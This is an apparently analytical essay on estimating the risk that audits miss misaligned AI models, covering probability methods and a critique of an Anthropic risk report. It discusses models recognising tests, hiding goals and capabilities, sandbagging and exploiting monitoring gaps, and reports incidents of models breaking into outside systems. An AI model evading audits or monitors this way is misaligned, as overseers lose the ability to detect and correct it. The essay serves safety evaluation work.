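When each draw produces a probability, the number of draws needed depends on the distribution's relative spread rather than its mean. Deng got the same numbers for an error factor of 3 whether the mean was 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶, so a low risk doesn't in itself require more draws.

Making more inputs uncertain requires more draws. Suppose p has a Beta(1,19) distribution and h a Beta(1,9) distribution, which keep their means at 0.05 and 0.1. If all three inputs are independent, the mean risk is still 0.001, but the standard deviation of the risk rises from 0.0008 to 0.0022, and the number of draws needed to estimate the mean rises to about 129,000. A laptop can make that many draws in well under a second. When each calculation is slow, the NRC guidance suggests Latin hypercube sampling, which divides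 each distribution into slices of equal probability and draws once from each slice, so that a smaller sample covers the whole range.

None of this adds knowledge about the audit. A million draws from Beta(4,1) estimate its mean very precisely, but the distribution is still based on three saboteurs and a uniform prior.

Putting a pessimistic value of every input into the formula, instead of running the simulation, can greatly overstate the risk. With the three distributions above, the 95th percentiles are 0.146 for p, 0.527 for m and 0.283 for h, and their product is 0.022, more than 20 times the mean risk. All three inputs are that bad together in only one draw in 8,000. An NRC report on predicting cracks in reactor components warns against combining pessimistic inputs this way, because nobody has stated how pessimistic the result is.

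### Separate loops for chance and lack of knowledge

Each draw in this procedure represents a state of knowledge. If d is 0.84, the risk is 0.0008, and the procedure does not simulate whether a catastrophe happens. A fuller simulation can do so by adding an inner loop that simulates outcomes for each draw of d.

The outer loop draws a value of d. The inner loop holds that value fixed and simulates many cases, determining in each whether the model is misaligned, whether the audit misses the misalignment, and whether a catastrophe follows. The fraction of cases that end in catastrophe estimates R for that value of d. The outer loop then draws another d, and the process repeats. According to the NRC report on cracks, the inner loop addresses how likely the event is, and the outer loop addresses how confident the analysts are in that likelihood.

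Food safety analysts use the same method. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) describes its use in studying the contamination of farm-pasteurised milk by a dangerous strain of E. coli. The amount of contamination varies, and the analysts are also unsure how much it varies. They first draw the parameters of that variation, then use them to simulate contamination. If the results change a lot between sets of parameters, it may be worth collecting more data.

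Merging the loops hides the effect of uncertainty about d. Suppose an analyst draws d once, simulates a single case with it, records 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and repeats. The records still average 0.001, the correct overall probability. But about 999 in 1,000 are zeros, so the 5th and 95th percentiles are both 0, and a narrow distribution for d would produce the same records as a wide one with the same mean.

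For a single audit the inner loop is unnecessary, because the formula gives R exactly once d is known. With an inner loop, estimating a probability of 0.001 to within a relative standard error of 10% would take about 100,000 cases per outer draw, or a billion cases for 10,000 draws. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) also omit the inner loop from their models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They draw each uncertain parameter from its distribution and then calculate the risk without further randomness, so the spread in their results represents only lack of knowledge. They leave out the two-loop version to keep the method simple but mention it as a possible extension. An inner loop is useful when the chance part has no convenient formula, for example if a model makes a varying number of attempts at sabotage and each failed attempt changes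 how closely people watch it.

### Why the mean is enough for expected risk

The simulated mean came out at 0.001 with p and h fixed and again with p and h uncertain. This follows from the shape of the formula. Suppose that learning d would tell an analyst nothing about p or h. Hold d at some value x. The expected risk is then

E[R | d = x] = (1 − x) × E[p × h]

Averaging over all the values x that d might take, each weighted by its probability, gives

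E[R] = (1 − E[d]) × E[p × h]

Only the first factor involves d, and it depends only on d's mean, so any two distributions for d with the same mean give the same expected risk. The proof holds even if p and h depend on each other, as long as neither depends on d. If p and h are also independent of each other, E[p × h] is the product of their means.

The proof requires the analyst's uncertainty about d to be independent of their uncertainty about p and h. An analyst who would raise h on learning that the audit was poor doesn't meet this condition. The events themselves can still depend on each other, since each factor is conditional on the ones before it.

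The expected risk is the right figure for the probability of catastrophe because it combines both kinds of uncertainty. EPRI and Deng both give the general version of the result for nuclear plants, which is that using the mean of each input gives the mean of the output when the failures that together cause an accident are independent. The NRC guidance therefore requires the mean of an uncertain input's distribution as its point estimate.

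The result depends on R being linear in m. A second audit with the same unknown detection probability would put m² into the formula, and then the spread of d would matter as well as its mean. The same problem can arise in calculating h. Suppose a misaligned model causes a catastrophe at a constant rate λ, so the probability over a period T is h = 1 − e^(−λT). This curve flattens as λ rises, so using the mean of λ gives a value of h that is slightly too high. For an emergency diesel generator that has to run for 24 hours, Deng calculated a mean failure probability of 0.0189, whereas using the mean failure rate gave 0.0190. Collier and Reistle show that the gap becomes noticeable over long operating times, then disappears as both figures approach 1.

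The audit credit causes a much larger problem, because 1/m curves steeply. The running example's credit of 5 comes from dividing by the expected risk. An analyst might instead calculate 1/m for each draw and average the results. Under Beta(4,1) that average is infinite, because values of m very close to 0 are too common for it to converge. A simulation would still produce a finite average, but it would tend to jump upwards whenever a draw of m was closer to 0 than any before it.

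Collier and Reistle list quotients among the cases where a point estimate differs from the mean. They approximate the mean of X/Y, for independent X and Y, by multiplying the ratio of the means by 1 + Var(Y)/E(Y)². In their example both quantities have a mean of 0.1, and the mean quotient is 2.6, although the ratio of the means is 1. Applied to 1/m under Beta(4,1), the approximation gives a plausible 8.3, but the true mean is infinite. The safe order is to average the risks first and divide once at the end.

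### Best guesses

If expected risk depends only on the mean of d, an analyst can use the mean in place of the full distribution. But people asked for a best guess often give the most likely value or the middle of their range, and these can be far from the mean when the distribution is lopsided.

Under Beta(4,1) the probability that m is below x is 1 − (1 − x)⁴. Setting this to 0.5 gives the median.

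| Value used for m | m | Risk R | Audit credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.0010 | 5 |
| Median | 0.16 | 0.0008 | 6.3 |
| Mode | 0 | 0 | Infinite |

With a uniform prior, three catches and no misses give d a density of 4d³, which is highest at d = 1, a perfect audit. The mode of the risk is therefore 0, and using it would imply that three successful trials had eliminated the risk. The median is less absurd, but it understates the expected risk by a fifth.

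The NRC report on cracks allows either the mean or the median as the best estimate of an uncertain quantity, depending on the application. Here only the mean, 0.001, is the probability that a catastrophe happens. Murray and colleagues ask experts for the most likely value and the lowest and highest plausible values, then fit a distribution to all three, so they don't have to use the most likely value as the mean.

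A high best guess makes the problem worse. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that the audit is excellent, with d = 0.99, and allows a 5% chance that something has gone badly wrong and d is only 0.2. Perhaps the model can recognise the audit's test scenarios. The best guess for m is 0.01, but its mean is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.0095 + 0.04 = 0.0495

The mean miss probability, 0.0495, is about five times the best guess of 0.01. The risk is therefore 0.00025 instead of 0.00005, and the credit is 20 instead of 100. About 81% of the mean, 0.04, comes from the case the analyst considers unlikely. Making the excellent audit perfect would lower the mean only to 0.04, while halving the 5% doubt would lower it to 0.030. The analyst would therefore do better to investigate whether the model recognises the tests than to refine an audit that probably works.

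Percentiles can completely hide this kind of doubt. Since m is 0.01 with probability 0.95, every percentile of the risk up to and including the 95th is 0.00005. The mean is five times the 95th percentile. Someone who reported the median with a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile would give 0.00005 for all three figures and omit most of the risk.

The effect is milder in the running example, where the poor audits are spread over a smooth tail. Under Beta(4,1), d has a 6% chance of being below 0.5, and those values account for 19% of the expected risk.

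### Equal means, different tails

Suppose a developer has run 98 independent audit trials on varied seeded models, with 79 catches and 19 misses. A uniform prior then gives Beta(80,20). Beta(80,20) and Beta(4,1) both have a mean of 0.8, so both give an expected risk of 0.001 and an audit credit of 5, but the distributions of the risk are quite different.

| Distribution for d | Mean risk | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
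|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4,1) | 0.0010 | 0.00006 | 0.0008 | 0.0026 |
| Beta(80,20) | 0.0010 | 0.0007 | 0.0010 | 0.0013 |

With 98 trials (Beta(80,20)), the true risk is unlikely to be much above 0.001 and has practically no chance of exceeding 0.002. With three trials (Beta(4,1)), it could well be close to zero, but there is also a 13% chance that it exceeds 0.002.

"Tail" here refers to the upper end of the distribution of R, which represents how high the estimate might go if analysts learned the true value of d. This tail differs between the two rows of the table. In the earlier example with d = 0.99, "tail" referred to the small chance of a very poor audit, which raised the mean miss probability and therefore the probability of catastrophe. Beta(4,1) also has a longer tail of poor audits than Beta(80,20), but a larger share of excellent audits balances it, so the means are equal. Someone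 deciding on expected risk alone, with no chance to learn more, would therefore treat the two cases identically. Neither tail describes how severe a catastrophe might be, because the formula counts only whether one happens.

### When detection and harm are linked

So far, the uncertainty about d has been independent of the uncertainty about h. If the two are dependent, the expected risk can change even if both means stay the same.

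Suppose there is an 80% chance that the model is only moderately capable, in which case m is 0.1 and h is 0.05. There is a 20% chance that it is highly capable, in which case m is 0.6 and h is 0.3. The means are the familiar ones:

E[m] = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2

E[h] = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.1

But the mean of the product is

E[m × h] = 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.004 + 0.036 = 0.04

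Multiplying by p gives an expected risk of 0.002, double the running example's figure. The highly capable model accounts for 90% of it. The risk without an audit is still 0.005, so the credit falls to 2.5. This matches the earlier case in which h was 0.2 for the models an audit misses. Here, that value of h is a result of the calculation (0.04 / 0.2), because a miss is much more likely with the highly capable model.

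The general formula is

E[R] = p × (E[m] × E[h] + Cov(m, h))

where the covariance is the correlation between m and h multiplied by their standard deviations. In the example the correlation is 1 and the covariance is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, as large as the product of the means. A weaker link still has an effect. If 1 − d and h have the Beta(1,4) and Beta(1,9) distributions used above and a correlation of 0.5, the expected risk is about 0.0014.

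The direction of the link also matters. The next table keeps a 20% chance that m is 0.6 and a 20% chance that h is 0.3, and changes only how often the two occur together.

| How the high values coincide | Expected risk | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Always together | 0.0020 | 0.0090 |
| Independently | 0.0010 | 0.0015 |
| Never together | 0.00075 | 0.0015 |

Capability gives a reason to expect a positive link between m and h. A model that is better at reasoning about its situation may be better at recognising a test and keeping its goals out of its answers, which raises m. The same ability may help it plan, avoid monitoring and do more damage in use, which raises h. An analyst who is unsure how capable a model is, or how capable its successor will be, is therefore unsure about both inputs.

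The correlation could also be negative. A model that misbehaves recklessly may be dangerous and easy to catch, like the overt saboteurs. The NRC report on cracks describes a similar case with leaks from reactor pipes. Assuming a high leak rate can reduce the number of failures the full model predicts, even though the assumption seems pessimistic, because bigger leaks are easier to detect. No audit trial has measured the correlation between m and h for dangerously misaligned models. A positive correlation seems more worrying for models that hide their goals, but its size is a matter of judgement.

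When several steps in an attack depend on one cause, such as the attacker's skill, Murray and colleagues represent the link by making that cause a separate input to their risk model. Their experts also estimate each parameter at about five levels of AI capability, represented by benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. An audit model could combine the two ideas by first drawing the AI's capability level in each repetition, then drawing m and h from distributions for that level. Experts would only need to answer concrete questions, such as how likely the audit is to miss an AI that can do a certain task, and the correlation between m and h would follow from their answers.

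Adding draws to a simulation can't compensate for leaving out the link between m and h. In the first example, a simulation that samples them separately will converge on 0.001, and its standard error will shrink even though the estimate isn't improving. *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* (2021) gives the Fukushima nuclear disaster as an example of unrecognised dependence. The plant had backup generators for redundancy, but they were in the same place, and flooding from the tsunami disabled them together.

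### After a clean audit

All these figures are forecasts made before the audit. The earlier formula for the probability of misalignment after a clean result took m as known. When m is uncertain, the probability that a model is misaligned and passes is p × m averaged over the distribution of m, or p × E[m]. The probability of a clean audit is the average of p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f), where f is the false-alarm rate. Dividing one by the other gives

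P(misaligned | clean) = p × E[m] / [p × E[m] + (1 − p) × (1 − f)]

So the mean of m is again enough, and the mean of f is also enough if f is uncertain but independent of the other inputs. This justifies using m = 0.2 in the earlier figure of 0.0104 for the running example.

A plausible alternative gives a different answer. An analyst might apply the formula for a known m to each draw from Beta(4,1) and average the resulting probabilities. To make the difference visible, suppose p is 0.5 and there are no false alarms. The formula for a known m then simplifies to m/(1 + m), and the two methods give

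- correct: 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.167
- averaged: E[m / (1 + m)] = 0.153

The second method is wrong because it doesn't update the distribution of m after the clean result. A clean result is more likely if the audit is poor at catching misaligned models, so it is evidence for a higher m. In this example, the probability of a clean audit is proportional to 1 + m. Reweighting the distribution by that factor raises the mean of m from 0.2 to 0.222. Averaging m/(1 + m) over the reweighted distribution gives the correct answer, 0.2 / 1.2 ≈ 0.167.

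The mistake always favours the audit when m is the only uncertain input. As m rises, the probability of misalignment rises more and more slowly, so the average of the outputs is lower than the output at the average m. Collier and Reistle state that the mean of a quotient is always greater than the quotient of the means. That is true of the independent, positive quantities in their example, but here m appears in both the numerator and the denominator, which reverses the inequality.

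The error hardly matters at the running example's p of 0.05, where the correct probability is 0.0104 and the averaged one is 0.0103. It is small because misaligned models are so rare that a clean audit provides very little evidence about m. The error is larger when the analyst seriously suspects before the audit that the model is misaligned.

In a simulation, the correct method is to store, for each draw, the probability of a clean audit followed by a catastrophe (p × m × h) and the probability of a clean audit. The analyst averages each list and divides the first average by the second. This also works when the inputs are linked. In the capability example, the averages are 0.002 and 0.96, so the risk after a clean audit is 0.0021, compared with 0.0010 if m and h are independent. For percentiles, the analyst weights every draw by its probability of a clean audit.

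## When several audits or claims share the same unknown

A developer that doubts its audit can commission another one. A misaligned model then gets through only if both audits miss it, so the risk depends on m², and the mean of m is no longer enough to calculate it. Nuclear analysts faced the same problem in plants that use pairs of identical parts as backups for each other.

### Two valves with one failure rate

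Suppose a plant has two identical valves side by side, and the system works if either one opens. The analyst doesn't know the failure probability q of this type of valve, but thinks 0.1 and 0.3 are equally credible. (Real valves are far more reliable.) Because both valves are of the same type, q is either 0.1 for both or 0.3 for both. The chance that both fail is therefore either 0.01 or 0.09, with a mean of 0.05. Squaring the mean of q, which is 0.2, gives 0.04, which is too low.

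The difference arises only because the analyst doesn't know q. If the analyst knew q, the valves would fail independently, unlike the backup generators at Fukushima, which failed together because one flood reached them all. When q is unknown, a failure of the first valve raises the probability that q is 0.3 from 0.5 to 0.75, which raises the chance that the second valve fails from 0.2 to 0.25. The correct probability that both fail is therefore 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Apostolakis and Kaplan described this effect in 1981, and nuclear analysts call it state-of-knowledge correlation.

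The error from squaring the mean grows with the uncertainty. In *Representation of parameter uncertainty with evidence theory in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Le Duy, Vasseur and colleagues consider two motor-operated valves whose shared failure probability has a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 8. If its mean is 0.00021, squaring the mean gives 4.4 × 10⁻⁸, but the mean of the square is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, about five times as large. Confusing the mean with the median also matters more once the number is squared. Le Duy and colleagues calculate that the chance of the pair's failure probability exceeding one in a million is 3% if 0.00021 is the mean and nearly 11% if it is the median.

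### Jensen's inequality

Jensen's inequality extends the valve result from squares to any function g whose graph curves upwards, which mathematicians call a convex function:

E[g(X)] ≥ g(E[X])

If a graph curves upwards, the average output is at least as large as the output at the average input. This is because the curve never goes below its tangent at the average input. The tangent is a straight line, so its average height equals its height at the average input, where it touches the curve. The curve's average height must be at least that much. The inequality reverses if the graph curves downwards. The two sides are equal if the graph is a straight line, as it is with a single audit, where the risk is a straight line in m.

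For squares, the size of the gap is known exactly:

E[m²] = E[m]² + Var(m)

With two audits, the variance of m therefore adds directly to the chance that both miss.

### Repeated audits of one model

Suppose three teams use the same method to audit one misaligned model. They share a detection probability d, which the analyst represents with Beta(4,1), and for any given d they succeed or fail independently. Each team misses with probability m = 1 − d, so the chance that all three miss is E[m³], or about 0.029. Cubing the mean of m gives 0.2³ = 0.008, less than a third of the correct figure.

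The general formula follows from the rule for updating a Beta distribution. Each miss turns Beta(a,b) into Beta(a,b + 1). The first audit therefore misses with probability b/(a + b), the second misses with probability (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) if the first did, and so on. For n audits,

E[mⁿ] = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1)

With Beta(4,1), the probability that three audits all miss a misaligned model is 1/5 × 2/6 × 3/7 = 0.029. The factors rise because each miss makes it more likely that the method is poor. If three audits have missed a misaligned model, a fourth has only an even chance of catching it.

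| Audits | Chance that all miss, shared d | Same, using the mean of d | Audit credit, shared d | Same, using the mean of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.04 | 15 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.029 | 0.008 | 35 | 125 |
| 5 | 0.0079 | 0.00032 | 126 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0000001 | 1,001 | 9.8 million |

Under these assumptions, three audits still lower the running example's risk substantially, from 0.005 to 0.00014. But an analyst who multiplied the means would report 0.00004, and the relative error grows with each added audit.

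Knowing more about the method becomes useful when several audits share it. Beta(4,1) and Beta(80,20) gave the same expected risk for one audit, but for three audits the chance that all miss is 0.029 under Beta(4,1) and 0.009 under Beta(80,20), close to the 0.008 for a d of exactly 0.8.

A simulation should draw d once per repetition and use that value for all three audits. Code that draws a fresh d for each audit will converge on 0.008. This mistake is easy to make in software that stores each audit as a separate event with its own distribution.

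Even 0.029 may be too low, because it assumes the three audits are independent once d is fixed. Teams that run the same scenarios on the same model may get nearly the same results. If the first audit's outcome determined the other two, all three would miss with probability 0.2, and the second and third would add no information. The earlier calculation for *AuditBench* used the same formula to get a 27% chance that all sixteen runs on a new behaviour would fail, but the spread in d came from differences between hidden behaviours rather than from doubt about one method.

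### A method that may be blind

Beta(4,1) practically rules out a useless audit, because it puts the probability that d is below 0.05 at about 6 in a million. That is a lot of confidence to base on three overt saboteurs. An analyst might reasonably allow that the method can't detect the misalignment in question at all, perhaps because the model recognises every test scenario.

Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that the method is blind to this kind of misalignment, so d = 0, and otherwise d = 0.9. The mean of d is 0.81, slightly better than in the running example. The chance that three audits all miss is

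0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.1009

Using the mean miss probability would give 0.19³ = 0.0069, which is too low by a factor of about 15.

One audit misses with probability 0.19, two both miss with probability 0.109, and three all miss with probability 0.101. More audits can't bring this probability below 0.1, the probability of blindness. The audit credit therefore can't exceed 10, and the risk in the running example can't fall below 0.0005. Halving the probability of blindness would halve this minimum risk.

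Adding an audit by a different method can bring the miss probability below the floor. Suppose a second method also has a 0.1 probability of blindness and a d of 0.9 otherwise, and that blindness in one method is independent of blindness in the other. One audit by each then leaves a miss probability of 0.19 × 0.19 = 0.036, which is lower than either method alone could reach with any number of audits. Methods usually share some weaknesses, though. If there is a 0.05 probability that both are blind, and each still has a 0.1 probability of blindness overall, the miss probability is 0.069.

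Two audit methods with different names may miss mostly the same problems. A scripted interview and an automated test scenario both depend on a problem showing in the model's behaviour. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's worked example, the second AI agent caught less than a tenth of what the first missed, because both came from the same model family.

A search that Anthropic ran in 2026 had a blind spot of this kind. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins to real outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed another set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found this set in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth break-in,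 which rescanning the original 141,000 transcripts could not have found.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The company found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much better evidence than a repeat of the first scan, but the wider search could still miss incidents however carefully Claude reviewed, because Claude read only the transcripts that the first stage flagged.

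### Several models instead of several audits

Shared uncertainty doesn't always make things worse. Suppose a developer has three misaligned models and audits each of them once, with the same method and the same unknown d. The chance that the audits miss all three models is again 0.029 instead of 0.008. But a developer may care more about the chance that at least one gets through, and that chance falls. With a d of exactly 0.8 it is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. With Beta(4,1) it is

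1 − E[d³] = 1 − 4/7 = 0.429

The function 1 − (1 − m)³ curves downwards, so Jensen's inequality works in the opposite direction.

| Misaligned models that get through | d is exactly 0.8 | Shared d from Beta(4,1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 0.571 |
| One | 0.384 | 0.286 |
| Two | 0.096 | 0.114 |
| Three | 0.008 | 0.029 |

The expected number of missed models is 0.6 in both columns. Sharing d moves probability from the middle to the ends, because a good method tends to catch all three models and a poor one tends to miss several.

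Whether a shared d raises or lowers the risk depends on how the harm arises. If any one missed model could cause the full catastrophe, a shared d slightly lowers the risk. If the worst outcome requires several misaligned models to go undetected, perhaps because they would otherwise monitor and expose each other, a shared d raises it. An analyst can't call assuming independence cautious or reckless without knowing which case the calculation represents.

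Sharing an unknown d often changes the chance of at least one catastrophe very little. If each missed model has a separate 0.1 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe from the three misaligned models is 0.058 with a shared unknown d and 0.059 with a d of exactly 0.8. The errors in the repeated-audit table are far larger, and they all make the audit look more effective than it is.

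### What a clean record is worth

Developers often have a series of clean audits. Suppose five successive models come from one lineage and have similar training, with a prior probability of 0.2 that all five share the same dangerous misalignment and 0.8 that none has it. The developer audits each model once, and all five audits come back clean. For simplicity, assume there are no false alarms.

With the possibly blind method, the chance of five clean audits is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1⁵ = 0.10001 if the lineage is misaligned, and 1 if it isn't. Bayes' theorem gives

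0.2 × 0.10001 / (0.2 × 0.10001 + 0.8) = 0.024

Using the mean d of 0.81, the chance that a misaligned lineage passes all five audits is 0.19⁵ = 0.00025, and the posterior probability of misalignment is 0.00006. The two answers differ by a factor of about 400.

| Clean audits | P(misaligned) with possible blindness | P(misaligned) using the mean of d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
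| 2 | 0.027 | 0.0089 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.0017 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.00006 |

Almost everything we can learn from the record comes from the first two audits. The misaligned lineages that pass both are almost all ones the method can't detect, and further clean results provide no evidence about those.

The clean record also doesn't show that the method works. A blind method always produces clean audits, so five of them raise the probability that the method is blind from 0.1 to 0.122. The record is therefore slight evidence against good auditing, though a developer might cite it as proof.

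The ambiguity is worse when the prior is also unknown. Suppose that misalignment arises independently in each model with probability p. An audit with detection probability d then raises an alarm with probability p × d. This is 0.018 whether p is 0.02 and d is 0.9 or p is 0.9 and d is 0.02, so five clean audits in a row have a 91% chance in both cases. The same record could therefore come from a developer whose models are nearly all safe and whose audits are excellent, or from one whose models are nearly all misaligned and whose audits are almost useless. A longer clean record would lower the estimate of p × d without separating p from d, so only the prior or other evidence can favor one explanation over the other.

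A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, separates these two factors in discussing Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. It treats the chance that the assessment would have detected coherent misalignment as one quantity, the "reliability of the assessment". It also argues that current assessments aren't critical, because models at this level seem unlikely, on priors, to cause a catastrophe. If so, the low risk comes mainly from p and h, and doubts about d matter less. As models become more capable, this argument will weaken, and the case for low risk will have to rely more on the assessment.

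Auditing seeded models separates the factors because p is fixed at 1, so a clean audit can only be a miss. In the lineage example, suppose the developer also audits one seeded model that fully represents the feared misalignment. If the audit caught the misalignment, that would rule out blindness and lower the probability that the lineage is misaligned from 0.024 to 0.0000025. If the audit missed it, the probability would rise to 0.116. Either result would change the estimate far more than another clean audit of a real model.

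We can't expect a seeded model to be fully representative, for the reasons that apply to any trial on seeded models. If there is an even chance that the seeded model shares the blind spot, catching it lowers the probability of blindness from 0.1 to 0.053 and the probability of misalignment from 0.024 to 0.013. Further catches of the same kind don't change either probability, just as catching more overt saboteurs left the probability of transfer unchanged.

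A clean audit by a different method would lower the probability of misalignment more than another by the same method. If the second method's inability to detect misalignment is unrelated to the first's, one clean audit by the second lowers the probability from 0.024 to 0.0047.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Whole arguments can share an unknown, as audits can. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers two of its models, Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2, and has eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to assess and control them.

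The August layout is new; Anthropic's February report began with prior expectations about the model. But Anthropic already relied on the absence of covert capabilities in April, when it wrote in a risk update on Mythos Preview that it did not believe the model's deception capabilities "rise to the level of invalidating our evidence".

The August report measures risk as the expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. It sets aside misalignment that someone engineers on purpose (Claim 8) and harm by routes outside its list of eight pathways (Claim 7). It then divides the rest into three terms, which add up:

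covered risk = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent

Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for the tests to miss. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the term for each type is the product of the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that goes unmitigated.

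| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim before mitigation | Anthropic's claim about mitigation | What would rise if Claim 1 failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) | Harm and unmitigated fraction |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) | Probability and unmitigated fraction |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) | Probability and unmitigated fraction |

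The last column follows from the evidence for each claim. Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, but it rates the harm as low partly because it has seen no sign of covert misbehaviour as well. It considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely partly because it found none in earlier models, which assumes that it would have noticed. It expects to mitigate most harm because its monitoring would probably catch at least one of a model's attempts. A model with strong covert capabilities would weaken all three inferences at once. thezvi points out that Anthropic accepts, near the end of the section, that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

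Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company accepts that models may also understand their oversight better than researchers think. That would weaken the behavioural tests and reduce confidence that models can't exploit gaps in the monitoring.

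The mean of a sum is the sum of the means even when the terms share an unknown, so adding the means of the three terms introduces no error in the expected risk. The shared unknown only makes all three terms tend to be high together. But multiplying the means of factors within a term does introduce an error when those factors share an unknown, as it did when m and h were linked.

Some invented numbers for unknown pervasive misalignment illustrate its size. Suppose Claim 1 has a 0.1 chance of being false. If it is true, the misalignment has a probability of 0.01 and 20% of the harm goes unmitigated. If it is false, the misalignment has a probability of 0.1, because a quiet history is then much weaker evidence, and 90% of the harm goes unmitigated. The means of the two factors are 0.019 and 0.27, and their product is 0.0051. The correct mean is

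0.9 × 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0018 + 0.009 = 0.0108

This is about twice the product of the means, and 83% of it comes from the case where Claim 1 is false. Rating each factor separately and then combining the ratings would hide that.

thezvi makes the same objection to Claim 6 in words. If pervasive misalignment exists, it has already escaped detection, so Anthropic is unlikely to have mitigated it. The objection is sound as far as mitigation depends on noticing the problem. The wording "somewhat likely" suggests that Anthropic shares some of the doubt.

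Claim 5 has a version of the repeated-audit problem, because it relies on the monitoring catching at least one of many attempts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the monitoring catches each attempt with an average probability of 0.3. If ten attempts were independent, it would catch at least one with probability 0.97. But suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the model knows what the monitoring doesn't cover, in which case the monitoring catches nothing, and that otherwise it catches each attempt independently with probability 0.375. The average is still 0.3, but the chance of catching at least one falls to 0.79. thezvi also doubts the claim on practical grounds, because Anthropic didn't notice the unintended internet access in its cybersecurity tests until events at OpenAI prompted a review.

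### Support that does not rest on Claim 1

Anthropic supports the other claims with more than Claim 1, though the strength of this additional support varies. Without that support, the report's eight parts would form a single argument that depends on Claim 1.

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four sub-claims. Two of them, based on experience with earlier models and on the alignment assessment, depend heavily on the models' inability to hide. Anthropic concludes from each that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". The other two concern how such misalignment could arise. Anthropic did create pervasively misaligned models in experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, but it doubts that ordinary training would go so far. It also considers whether the specific training of Mythos 5 and Model 2 could have had this effect. These two arguments depend less on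 detection, although Anthropic notes that the misbehaviour in its experiments was easy to spot. They support only the weaker conclusion "somewhat unlikely", and the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents reduced Anthropic's confidence in the argument from experiments.

The overall conclusion of Claim 3 is "very unlikely", which is stronger than the conclusion of any of its four parts. Combining several pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they don't fail together. The two "unlikely" sub-claims resemble two audits that use the same method, which may be unable to detect misalignment. If there is a 0.1 chance that the models can hide from both, the two together can't reduce the probability of a misaligned model passing by more than a factor of 10. A larger reduction would require the arguments about training, which Anthropic rates as weaker.

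Claim 4 rests partly on the difficulty of causing a catastrophe. A model would have to get many things right to cause one by any of the eight pathways, and Anthropic judges that current models aren't capable enough. This argument depends on measuring a model's abilities fairly, not on detecting its goals, and the company acknowledges that a model could deliberately underperform in capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Covert capabilities would therefore weaken this argument too, though less directly.

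Some of the support for Claim 5 comes from barriers. Anthropic lists the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and sandboxing, which confines a model to a closed environment. Both can stop an action even if nobody suspects the model. The list includes reviews of code changes and classifiers that block suspicious actions, but these work only if they detect the danger. Anthropic also argues that deliberate underperformance in research is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, and that outside customers use the models less heavily and more cautiously than its own staff.

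Barriers have their own ways of failing. In the four cybersecurity incidents, a misconfiguration gave the models internet access they were not supposed to have. That failure had nothing to do with covert capabilities. This independence helps when uncertainty is shared, because a barrier that fails for unrelated reasons is still useful when the monitoring fails.

The evidence for Claim 1 comes mostly from tests. As thezvi summarises it, the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at misbehaving only on selected occasions. A model that recognised the tests and hid these abilities would produce similar results. The tests are therefore less reliable if a model is good at acting covertly, and repeating them can't rule that out.

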